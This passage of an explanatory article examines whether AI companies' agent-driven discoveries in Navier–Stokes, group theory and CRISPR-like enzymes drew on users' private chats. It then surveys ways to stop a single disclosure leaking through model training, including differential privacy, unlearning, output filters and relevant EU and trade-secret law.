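The scale of the search can explain how the agents got further than Buckmaster and Alpöge had. About 100 agents first spent roughly 50 hours on the Euler equations and found a blowup with no outside force, a result the pair had not published. OpenAI then moved agents from other problems to Navier–Stokes and put the Euler solution in their prompts. It also used Codex to collect the most useful ideas from each group and pass them to the others. The successful group had about 10,000 agents and finished 88 hours after the first agents started.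 Work on Navier–Stokes took 2.7 million messages and about 130 billion tokens.

The mathematician Terence Tao, who had read the pair's papers before they came out, saw no reason in principle why their method couldn't be extended to Navier–Stokes. So a large enough search starting from the Madrid papers could probably have found the remaining step.

Together, the rumour, the published method and the search can explain everything in the public record except possibly the resemblance that Alpöge noticed. Training on the drafts could still have contributed, but it isn't needed to explain anything made public so far. A careful comparison with the pair's unpublished proof could change that conclusion.

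### How far a similar method should move a reader

Bayes' rule shows how much a resemblance should count:

odds after = odds before × (probability of the resemblance if the chats mattered / probability if they did not)

Suppose a reader initially thinks there is a 5% chance (odds of 1 to 19) that training on the chats affected the proof. All the numbers in this table are hypothetical, and each row starts again from 5%.

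| What a comparison finds | Probability if the chats mattered | Probability if they did not | Ratio | Chance afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same broad method, already published | 0.9 | 0.6 | 1.5 | 7% |
| The same unpublished way of keeping the force smooth | 0.6 | 0.1 | 6 | 24% |
| The same private pun | 0.1 | 0.0001 | 1,000 | 98% |
| None of the unpublished steps | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.25 | 1% |

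The broad method is weak evidence that the model learned from the chats, because it would probably have appeared anyway. The pun is nearly conclusive because it would almost never arise by chance, even though a model trained on the chats would seldom reproduce it. Not finding the pun would mean very little, since in the table the pun has only a one in ten chance of appearing even if the model had learned from the chats.

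The first row uses a value of 0.6, even though few mathematicians were using the method, because readers only see the attempts that succeeded. If one approach works and the popular ones fail, every correct proof will use that approach, however few people believed in it. The probability should therefore reflect how many ways there are to solve the problem rather than how many experts favoured each one.

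Resemblances are also common when many people work on the same problem. Suppose 500 researchers have discussed an open problem with a chatbot, split evenly among ten published approaches. Whichever of these approaches a model uses, about 50 researchers will recognise it as their own. A complaint from one of them is sincere and understandable, but some researchers would have seen such a resemblance even if the company had not trained on any of their chats.

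The conclusion also depends on how likely the reader thought the claim was to begin with. A reader who started at 50% would move only to 60% after learning about the shared method. Two people can agree on how strongly the resemblance supports the claim and still disagree about whether OpenAI's model learned from the chats, because they started with different opinions about how companies use chats.

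### The records that would decide it

The mathematical physicist Peter Woit argues in *A Modest Proposal* that mathematicians should demand documentation of exactly how OpenAI got its result, including the agents, training data, prompts and dates. These records don't all help answer the same question.

- **Account records** would show which products the pair used, when training was on and whether they clicked any feedback buttons. The pair hold some of these themselves and could publish them.
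- **The training data for every checkpoint used in the search** would show whether the drafts were there. OpenAI would have to include the version it introduced partway through.
- **The prompts and agent messages** would show whether anyone suggested the method, and whether an agent had just opened a paper by Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa when it first proposed the layers.

Buckmaster and Alpöge could give OpenAI distinctive phrases from their unpublished drafts, and searching for those phrases could find even de-identified chats. If none appeared in the data from any stage of training, OpenAI almost certainly didn't train on the drafts in their original wording. It might still have trained on material derived from them, such as practice problems that another model wrote after reading the chats, so the search should include the sources of any such material.

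If the phrases turned up, OpenAI would still need to establish whether the model learned from them. It could check whether the model gives the pair's unpublished steps a higher probability than comparable steps from mathematicians whose chats OpenAI never used. Retraining the model without the drafts and repeating the search would be a more direct test, but Sébastien Bubeck, an OpenAI mathematician, put the cost of the search alone at several million dollars.

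The agents' messages are also limited evidence of where an idea came from. An agent that reads an idea in a paper may leave a record of opening the paper, but recalling an idea from the model's weights leaves no such record. If an agent suddenly proposed the right construction, the log could look the same whether the model had remembered it or worked it out.

### Thom and the non-sofic group

On August 1, OpenAI announced that its Astra model had settled ten open problems, including one by constructing the first known non-sofic group. In mathematics, a group is a set of operations that can be combined and reversed, such as the rotations of a cube. A group is sofic if rearrangements of a finite set of objects can imitate every finite part of it as closely as you like.

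Andreas Thom, a group theorist at TU Dresden, recognised the approach. He had published it with Gábor Kun, and he and a Dresden colleague had spent months discussing extensions of it with ChatGPT. According to Notebookcheck's *Plainly dishonest* (2026), he asked Bubeck and another OpenAI researcher, Mark Sellke, by email whether those chats had entered the training data and whether the system could access them while it worked on the proof. Sellke replied in one line that "that did not happen".

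Thom thinks this answered only his second question. After reading OpenAI's more guarded statement about Navier–Stokes, he called the reply dishonest. His complaint about the wording is strong. If OpenAI couldn't rule out having trained on Buckmaster's de-identified data, it is hard to see how Sellke could have ruled it out for Thom's, unless he had checked something specific to Thom's account or to that model, and he mentioned no such check. But an overconfident answer is not evidence that OpenAI did train on Thom's data. As of September 10, Thom had not claimed proof, and OpenAI had not publicly addressed his posts.

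The dates and settings neither confirm nor rule out Thom's claim. He turned training off on June 29, but OpenAI's opt-out applies only to new conversations, so his earlier chats may have been eligible for training. The eligibility of his colleague's chats would depend on the colleague's own settings. These facts are of little help without the date of the newest text in Astra's training data.

Thom's best evidence is that the model took an unpopular route. He says most researchers preferred methods based on quantum games, so he was surprised that Astra used his. Suppose the model had a 20% chance of succeeding by his route without his chats and an 80% chance if they had mattered. The likelihood ratio would be 4, so a reader who started out 5% confident that the chats mattered would become 17% confident. A popular method would justify a smaller increase. But 20% may well be too low, because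 the quantum-games route may not have worked and the published papers were available to any model.

A detailed comparison could help here, as it could with Navier–Stokes. The CyberSec Guru, a security blog, reports in *Did OpenAI's Group Theory Breakthrough Come From a Mathematician's Private ChatGPT Conversations?* that the decisive step builds on methods from Thom's published work with Kun. If the proof needs nothing beyond those papers, the private chats aren't needed to explain it. If it contains one of the extensions that Thom had discussed only with ChatGPT, his suspicion becomes much more serious.

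### The Copenhagen team and the CRISPR-like system

In September, Anthropic announced that about 950 Claude agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found a new enzyme system resembling CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that biologists use to edit genes. CNN's *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (2026) reports that a team at the University of Copenhagen had already shared unpublished work on the subject with Claude. Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research there, called Anthropic's result "essentially the same finding".

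Mestre did not allege deliberate copying. He thought it more likely that people had guided the agents' search more than Anthropic suggested. If so, the explanation would be in the prompts, so an investigator should ask for those before asking about the training data.

*Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (*The New York Times*, 2026) reports Anthropic's response that it had not trained Claude on user transcripts and that its biology team can't access them. This denial is broader than OpenAI's because it covers training as well as direct access. It would be hard to reconcile with Anthropic's terms if it referred to every Claude model, since those terms allow training on personal accounts by default, but it may be true of the model the agents used. To settle this, Anthropic would have to name the model and say which user data, if any, went into each stage of its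 training.

The resemblance is weaker evidence of a leak than it would be between two proofs, because both teams were looking for something that exists in nature and could have found the same system independently. The evidence would be stronger if the agents had used the Copenhagen team's private name for the system, repeated one of the team's errors, or gone straight to the right part of a database without a search that led there.

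### Is one conversation too small to matter?

Many people who dismiss these claims argue that a model won't retain a single chat among trillions of tokens. The pretraining experiments mostly support them, because one exposure usually had only a slight effect on the model.

A large search makes the argument stronger. Suppose an agent has a one in 100,000 chance of finding the key construction in each attempt. Over 100,000 attempts, the agents have a 63% chance of finding it at least once. If training on a chat makes each attempt 10% more likely to succeed, the overall chance rises only to 67%. With a million attempts, the agents would almost certainly succeed either way. So a small improvement from a chat makes the least difference in very large searches, like the one OpenAI ran.

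But the argument assumes one chat, one exposure and ordinary pretraining. The first assumption is false for a year of drafts. Fine-tuning on selected chats, or reusing one as a reinforcement learning problem, would violate the other two, and OpenAI has not described its training in enough detail to rule out either.

The opposing argument is that a model would be especially likely to remember a striking insight. Training changes a model most on text it predicted badly, and a new idea is hard to predict. If little other text bears on the same idea, later training may not overwrite the memory. Some people add that a model that forgot a brilliant insight would predict its training data slightly worse than one that remembered it.

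The last point is wrong for text that the model sees only once. The training software measures the loss on a text before the model learns from it, so remembering the text lowers the loss only if it helps predict later text. Remembering a unique idea would help predict very little until other people wrote about it.

Surprise is also a poor measure of importance. A random serial number is harder to predict than any theorem, and training does not give the theorem more weight for being important. Models don't readily recite random codes planted once in pretraining, as they would if they kept every surprising string after one exposure. Much of each sentence in a mathematical draft also follows from the one before, so only a few words may be surprising. Material from surprising texts did appear in unrelated answers in Sun and colleagues' experiments, but the models saw each text several times in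 small batches.

Neither argument fits Buckmaster and Alpöge's case very well. They had far more than one conversation, and repeated rewriting is a good way to teach a model the content of a text, so OpenAI can't dismiss their concern because of scale alone. But the older drafts, which had the most time to enter training, relied on a central method that was already public. The proof that went beyond that method was only three weeks old when OpenAI's agents finished.

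## Reducing the risk that a single disclosure leaks

A fact leaks through the weights only if every step occurs, from the text entering training to a stranger recognising the fact as true, so preventing any one step prevents the leak. The early steps are the best ones to prevent, because a developer with good records can show that a text never entered training, whereas nobody can show that no prompt will ever bring a fact out. Measures that act on the weights do not prevent leaks from stored chats, saved notes or shared folders.

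### Keeping the fact out of training

People can best protect a fact before they type it, by choosing a product whose terms exclude training, such as a business account or an API, or by running an open model on a computer they control. A provider's terms are a promise rather than experimental evidence, and these options cost money or are less convenient. They also don't protect information that people enter into other tools. In a survey cited in a Bloomberg Government article, about four in ten employees said they had entered sensitive work information into AI tools without permission. Grammar checkers, document editors and code completion tools now contain AI features, so an employee can send a draft to a model without opening a chatbot.

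Leaving out the decisive detail protects it whatever the provider does. The chemist can ask for help with "Compound A loses its magnetism at T kelvin" and put the name and number back herself. The chatbot can edit that sentence just as well, and a number she never typed can't leak through training, a court order or a security breach. Replacing either the name or the number breaks the link between them, but replacing both is safer if the rest of the chat describes the compound. This doesn't work when the person needs help with the detail itself, for example when she wants the chatbot to check the key step of a proof.

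If she has to include the detail, she can limit the copies by pasting one paragraph instead of the whole draft and by not asking for summaries that repeat the number. A single fact repeated across many drafts and long chats can become hundreds of exposures.

Deleting a chat helps only if the developer has not yet trained on it, so someone who regrets a disclosure should delete the chat the same day. A company can also send the provider a formal notice. The specialists in Bloomberg Government say a prompt notice can limit further spread and creates evidence that the company tried to protect its secret, but rarely restores confidentiality.

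### Cleaning the data before training

Developers can filter out personal data and secrets before training. Software is good at finding data with a fixed format, such as email addresses, card numbers and many access keys. Google filtered "certain personal information or other sensitive data" out of the training data for *VaultGemma* (2025), a model designed for privacy. Such filters take little compute, but a strict filter also removes harmless text, as when a rule against nine-digit numbers deletes part numbers along with account numbers. A more lenient filter misses secrets that look like ordinary prose.

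Removing names protects some secrets much better than others. It removes most of the secret in a diagnosis, which links a person to an illness. But a proof idea links a problem to a method, so, like the chemist's measurement, it is just as useful to a competitor without a name attached. A filter for unpublished ideas would also be very hard to write, because it would have to check that nobody had published the idea.

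Lee and colleagues and Kandpal and colleagues recommended deduplication in 2022, and it is now common when preparing web text. The web text used in *Hubble* had already been deduplicated with a Bloom filter, a compact record of text seen so far that lets software drop repeats without storing everything. The evidence for deduplication is strong, since recitation rises steeply with repetition in nearly every experiment, and it takes few resources.

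But deduplication leaves one copy, and it can miss reworded ones. The *Hubble* researchers trained some models on several paraphrases of each biography and could still extract personal details from them. Developers also repeat documents on purpose. When training VaultGemma, Google sampled documents from some sources up to seven times, though from most sources fewer than three times. A page that appears once on the web can therefore appear several times in training.

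### Limiting what a model can learn from one record

A filter has to recognise a secret, but differential privacy doesn't, because it limits how much any record can change the model. The developer first decides what counts as a record, such as one document or one person's data. The training method must then satisfy this rule for every possible record and every possible outcome:

probability of the outcome with the record ≤ e^ε × (probability without it) + δ

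An outcome is anything that can result from the training, such as the model answering "212 kelvin" when somebody asks about brelanite. The number ε (epsilon) sets the largest factor by which adding one record can raise the probability of an outcome, and δ (delta) is a small extra amount allowed on top of that. The same limit applies to how much removing the record can raise the probability.

Suppose an outcome would have a probability of 10⁻⁶, or one in a million, without the chemist's record. If ε is 2, then e² is about 7.39. With VaultGemma's δ of 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰, the limit is

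7.39 × 10⁻⁶ + 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ ≈ 7.39 × 10⁻⁶

So the record can raise the probability to one in 135,000 at most, and the real effect is usually much smaller. Asking repeatedly doesn't get around the rule, because the rule also limits how much the record can raise the probability that at least one of a million answers contains the number.

The same ε protects a yes-or-no secret far less. Suppose a model would give the right answer half the time without the record. Under the swapped rule, the probability of the wrong answer with the record can't fall below about 0.5 / 7.39, or 6.8%, so the rule allows the record to raise the chance of a right answer from 50% to about 93%.

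Developers usually meet the rule with a modified form of gradient descent, DP-SGD:

1. For each record in a batch, the software works out how that record would change the weights.
2. It shrinks any change that is larger than a fixed size.
3. It adds the changes together and adds random noise.
4. It updates the weights with the noisy total.

The noise hides a detail that appears in only one record, but the model can still learn a pattern shared by thousands of records. This works best with very large batches. VaultGemma trained on about 518,000 sequences in each update, compared with 1,024 for *Hubble*.

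### What VaultGemma gained and lost

In September 2025, Google released VaultGemma, a 1-billion-parameter model trained on the same 13-trillion-token mixture as its earlier model Gemma 2. Its differential privacy guarantee has an ε of at most 2 and a δ of at most 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰. The privacy unit is a sequence of 1,024 tokens, which may contain several short documents or part of a long one. Sinha and McKenna (2025) explain in *VaultGemma* that the model essentially does not learn a fact that occurs in only one sequence, but can generally supply one that occurs in many.

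Google tested the model on about a million samples of its training text, giving it 50 tokens of each and checking whether it produced the next 50. The model recited none of them, even when small errors were allowed. Every Gemma model trained without differential privacy had recited some text. However, most of the samples probably occur only once in the training text, and ordinary models rarely recite such text either. The mathematical guarantee is therefore much better evidence about single exposures than this test.

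Diwan, Wang and Alabi, in *Extractable Memorization from Differentially Private Large Language Model*, ran a harder test, using 14,460 passages that each occurred at least five times in the Pile, a public collection of text. VaultGemma completed 7.6% of them exactly, compared with 10.9% for a Gemma 2 model with about twice as many parameters. The difference in size may explain part of the gap, and the researchers couldn't confirm that VaultGemma had trained on these passages. VaultGemma's guarantee treats each copy of a passage as a separate record, so the result doesn't contradict it.

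The protection came at a high cost in quality:

| Test (score in %) | VaultGemma, 1 billion parameters | Gemma 3, 1 billion, no differential privacy | GPT-2, 1.5 billion, from 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia questions (TriviaQA) | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |
| Choosing a sensible continuation (HellaSwag) | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
| Easy science questions (ARC-Easy) | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |

The largest relative loss was on trivia, where a model has to recall individual facts. In *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026) found that models trained with differential privacy often write false statements in place of the facts they failed to learn. They had models write articles on recent science topics and used software to check the claims against Wikipedia. About 39.5% of VaultGemma's claims were supported, compared with 50.4% of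 Gemma 3's. GPT-2 scored 39.1%, although its training ended before those Wikipedia articles existed.

They also trained GPT-2 on invented facts. At ε values of 13 or less, it failed to learn even the facts it saw 900 times (60 times in each of 15 passes). The training set was tiny, so the noise interfered more with learning than it would in a run like VaultGemma's, and 900 is not a general threshold. But the result shows that differential privacy can block useful facts along with secret ones.

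Google doesn't seem to have released a successor. Google Research's list of privacy research, *Security, Privacy and Abuse Prevention*, shows none up to October 2026, though this is only weak evidence. A company would probably be reluctant to train its leading chatbot this way while doing so reduces quality so much.

Developers can also apply differential privacy only during fine-tuning. This takes less computation, but it does not protect anything the model learned in pretraining. *Empirical Privacy Variance* (2025) reports that copies of the same model, fine-tuned on the same data with the same ε and δ but different training settings, differed drastically in how much they revealed. Developers should therefore test the finished model with canaries.

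### When one secret fills ten records

The guarantee weakens very quickly when a secret occurs in several records. With n records, the factor is e^(nε). For an ε of 2 and an outcome that would otherwise have a probability of one in a million, the limits are as follows:

| Records containing the secret | Largest factor | Highest possible probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.4 | 1 in 135,000 |
| 2 | 55 | 1 in 18,000 |
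| 3 | 403 | 1 in 2,500 |
| 5 | 22,000 | 1 in 45 |
| 10 | 485 million | No useful limit |

With ten records, the guarantee no longer rules out the model revealing the secret, though the model would not necessarily do so. VaultGemma's sampling can cause this problem even when the author wrote the document only once. If Google sampled a document seven times, the factor would be about 1.2 million, so the guarantee would no longer limit the chance of a one-in-a-million outcome.

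User-level differential privacy fixes much of this by treating everything one person contributed as a single record. If a mathematician pastes 30 drafts into a chatbot, the drafts count as one record, and with an ε of 2 the ceiling goes back to one in 135,000. Sinha and McKenna consider this the better choice when the data maps clearly to users, as chats do.

Protecting all of a person's texts together also means the model learns less from people who write a lot, because the software has to limit the combined influence of their texts. The developer must also know which chats came from the same person, and de-identification can destroy that information. Replacing each user's name with a random label would keep their chats linked. But if a co-author discusses the same proof from another account, the secret is again in two records.

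User-level guarantees already work for simpler tasks. Slides from a 2026 USENIX conference describe a Google system that counts topics in AI conversations with a user-level ε of 1. The system only has to release noisy totals, which is much easier than training a chatbot to write well.

### Weakening a trace that is already there

*Hubble* recommends putting sensitive data early in training and using a large training set, both of which weakened memorisation in its experiments. For a model of a given size, training on five times as much text takes about five times as much computing. Early placement requires little extra computing, but the developer has to know which data is sensitive, and could then usually leave it out. Early placement makes more sense for whole categories of data, for example if the developer puts all user chats before the public text. It fails when a developer uses chats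 to fine-tune the finished model, since those chats then come last.

Machine unlearning tries to remove a text's influence after training. The surest way is to retrain the model without the text. Estimates cited in Bloomberg Government put the cost of training two older models, GPT-4 and Google's Gemini Ultra, at $78 million and $191 million, so no company is likely to retrain a model to remove one chat.

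*Unlearning at Scale* (2025) describes an exact alternative. During training, developers record the order of the data, the random choices and the learning rates. To remove a text later, they replay the run with that text's loss set to zero. This doesn't work for models trained without these records.

Most other methods fine-tune the model to make it worse at predicting the text. One of the simplest, gradient ascent, adjusts the weights to raise the loss on that text instead of lowering it. The developer may also train on other text to protect the model's general abilities. Tests published in 2025 and 2026 show several ways these methods can fail.

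**Private information may still be recoverable after unlearning.** Hu, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Recoverability of Private Information Unlearning in Large Language Models*, taught a model invented personal details, then applied five unlearning methods. In one test, the model answered questions about the removed postcodes with nonsense. But unlearning had pushed the correct characters to the bottom of the probability ranking, so the researchers recovered nearly all the postcodes by picking the least probable letter or digit at each step. An outsider would need the model's probabilities to do this, so the risk is greatest for models whose weights are public.

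**Unlearning may work only for some wordings of a question.** In *Can Scientific Claims Be Removed from Large Language Models?*, Paul, Patwardhan and Cohan (2026) wrote two sets of questions about the same claims from computer science papers and used one set to make an open 7-billion-parameter model forget the claims. The model's score on that set fell from 94% to 58%, but its score on the other set fell only from 89% to 88%. This is a serious weakness for protecting a mathematician's idea, because a competitor will ask about the problem in different words. *ShadowBench* (2026) reports a similar result with names. After unlearning, one model gave less information in response to direct questions about a name but kept most of its associations with that name.

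**Thorough unlearning may damage the model.** In one of Paul and colleagues' tests on medical claims, a different model did much worse on both sets of questions, and its score on a general knowledge test fell from 65% to 47%. The three methods tested on *Hubble* harmed the model's memory of similar texts it was supposed to keep.

**Unlearned knowledge may come back.** *Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (2025) reports that later fine-tuning can quickly restore it, even on unrelated data. A developer who uses unlearning to remove a secret and then updates the model would need to test again for the secret.

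Most of these experiments removed material the models had learned well. The *Hubble* targets had occurred 256 times in training. A text seen once should leave less to remove, but this also makes success very hard to check. If a test can't detect the text before unlearning, it will give the same result afterwards whether or not the method did anything.

Ribero (2026), in *New framework for auditing machine unlearning*, describes a stricter check of whether the altered model behaves more like the original or more like one retrained without the data. Of the simplified methods that Google tried, only one passed. The check requires a retrained model for comparison, but unlearning is meant to avoid retraining. Nachez, in *Machine unlearning*, notes that Google has not yet validated the check on language models.

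Even successful unlearning changes only the model's weights. In *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*, Xu, Du and colleagues (2026) conclude that testing a model is not enough to establish that information has been removed from the whole system. A request to remove the brelanite measurement should therefore also cover memory features, retrieval stores and agents' notes.

### Blocking the answer

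A filter on the chatbot's replies can stop a fact from getting out, but the fact stays in the weights, and anyone who obtains them can run the model without the filter. A filter takes little time or effort to add, so it can be a sensible emergency measure. It works best for a long, distinctive string such as an access key. If the secret is the number 212, a rule that blocks "212" would also block the boiling point of water in Fahrenheit, and it would miss "two hundred and twelve". The provider also has to store another copy of the secret, or a coded fingerprint of it, so that the filter can recognize it.

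### Records that could answer a later claim

A developer who expects disputes can keep, for every checkpoint, the dates, account settings and training data that would help settle them, a searchable index of the text that remained after filtering, and the results of any canary tests. OpenAI could have used these records to give Buckmaster a much clearer answer about his drafts. Keeping them costs little compared with training, but keeping the text conflicts with promises to delete it. The developer could compromise by keeping only a fingerprint of each passage, a short code calculated from its exact wording. If the mathematician later supplies the same passage, the developer can check for a match without having kept readable text. However, changing a single word changes the fingerprint, so this method can't show that a reworded version was absent.

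European privacy law gives developers another reason to keep records. According to IAPP's *Operational impacts of the EDPB's opinion on data protection in AI models*, a developer's assessment of whether its model is anonymous should document the likelihood that someone could extract personal data.

### Legal yardsticks

That advice follows from Opinion 28/2024, in which the European Data Protection Board (EDPB, 2024) set out when a model trained on personal data counts as anonymous. The likelihood that someone could extract personal data about people in the training data directly from the model must be insignificant, and so must the likelihood of obtaining it through queries, whether on purpose or by accident. The assessment must consider all the means that people are reasonably likely to use. National authorities decide case by case.

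The rules on anonymous data have since changed. In September 2025, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in *EDPS v SRB* that the same data can be personal for one organisation and anonymous for another (Joshi, Brookes and Young, *The EDPB's draft anonymization guidelines*, 2026). The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) followed this approach in its draft *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation*, which it adopted in July 2026 and opened for consultation until October 30 (Inside Privacy, *EDPB Publishes Draft Guidelines on Anonymisation*, 2026). A de-identified chat might therefore count as anonymous for an outside reviewer but as personal data for a provider that can still trace it to an account.

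These tests cover only information about people. A temperature or a lemma doesn't describe a person, so a model could meet the board's standard for anonymity and still reveal the chemist's measurement.

Trade-secret law may cover the measurement, but generally only while its owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. The specialists in Bloomberg Government argue that a company can lose this protection if a provider keeps, reuses or passes on the information, even if nobody trains a model on it. A company therefore needs a contract that limits storage and access, in addition to turning off training.

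They also point to cases in which a secret or improperly obtained data had already become part of a larger system. In *Waymo v. Uber*, a dispute over self-driving car designs, the court treated this as irreparable harm. In its case against the photo company Everalbum, the US Federal Trade Commission required the company to delete both the improperly obtained biometric data and the models trained on it. These cases involved companies accused of taking or misusing data, so they are weaker guides to what happens when an employee voluntarily pastes a secret into a chatbot.

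### A password, a diagnosis and a proof idea

Suppose three people use personal chatbot accounts that allow training on their chats. One pastes in a password of 12 random letters and digits. Another, a doctor, mentions a named patient's epilepsy. The third, a mathematician, pastes in 30 drafts based on an unpublished idea.

For the differential privacy row of the table, suppose that without these chats the model would name epilepsy in 1% of its answers about the patient and suggest the mathematician's method, one of 50 plausible ones, 2% of the time. The password has about 3 × 10²¹ possible values. Each guarantee has an ε of 2 and VaultGemma's δ.

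| | Password | Diagnosis | Proof idea |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposures | One | One | At least 30, reworded |
| Effect of removing names | Hides whose password it is | Removes most of the secret unless other details identify the patient | Almost none |
| Effect of removing near-duplicates | None | None | Removes similar drafts but misses thorough rewrites |
| Highest probability with differential privacy | 1 in 9 billion | 7.4% | 15% with user-level protection; no useful limit if each draft is a record |
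| Can a stranger check it? | Yes, by trying it | Rarely | Yes, by working through it |
| Best measure beforehand | Leave it out | Leave out the name and identifying details | Use a route that excludes training |
| Best measure afterwards | Change it | Delete the chat before the next training run | Delete the chats and secure credit for the idea |

The password is the easiest to protect. Its owner almost never needs to show it to a chatbot, and changing it makes every copy useless, including those in logs and backups, which is more than deletion or unlearning could do. If the owner doesn't change it, the greater danger is that someone reads a stored chat, because a model is very unlikely to reproduce a random string after a single exposure.

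The doctor can't change the diagnosis, but can usually get the same help by writing "a patient in her forties" instead of her name. If the name is already in the chat, the model is still unlikely to connect it with epilepsy after one exposure. A stranger who saw the model make that connection would have little reason to trust it, though even an unconfirmed rumour could harm the patient. Stored copies of the chat are again the more immediate risk, so the clinic should choose a service whose contract limits who can read the chats and how long the provider keeps them.

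The proof idea is the hardest of the three to protect. The mathematician can't leave it out if she wants help with it, removing names doesn't hide it, and her rewrites give the model varied versions to learn from. She needs to choose a safe way to use a model before the first draft, such as a business account whose chats aren't used for training or a model that runs on her own computer. If she has already used a personal account, she can turn training off, delete the chats, and then post a dated version of the proof, which gives up secrecy but establishes that she had the idea first.
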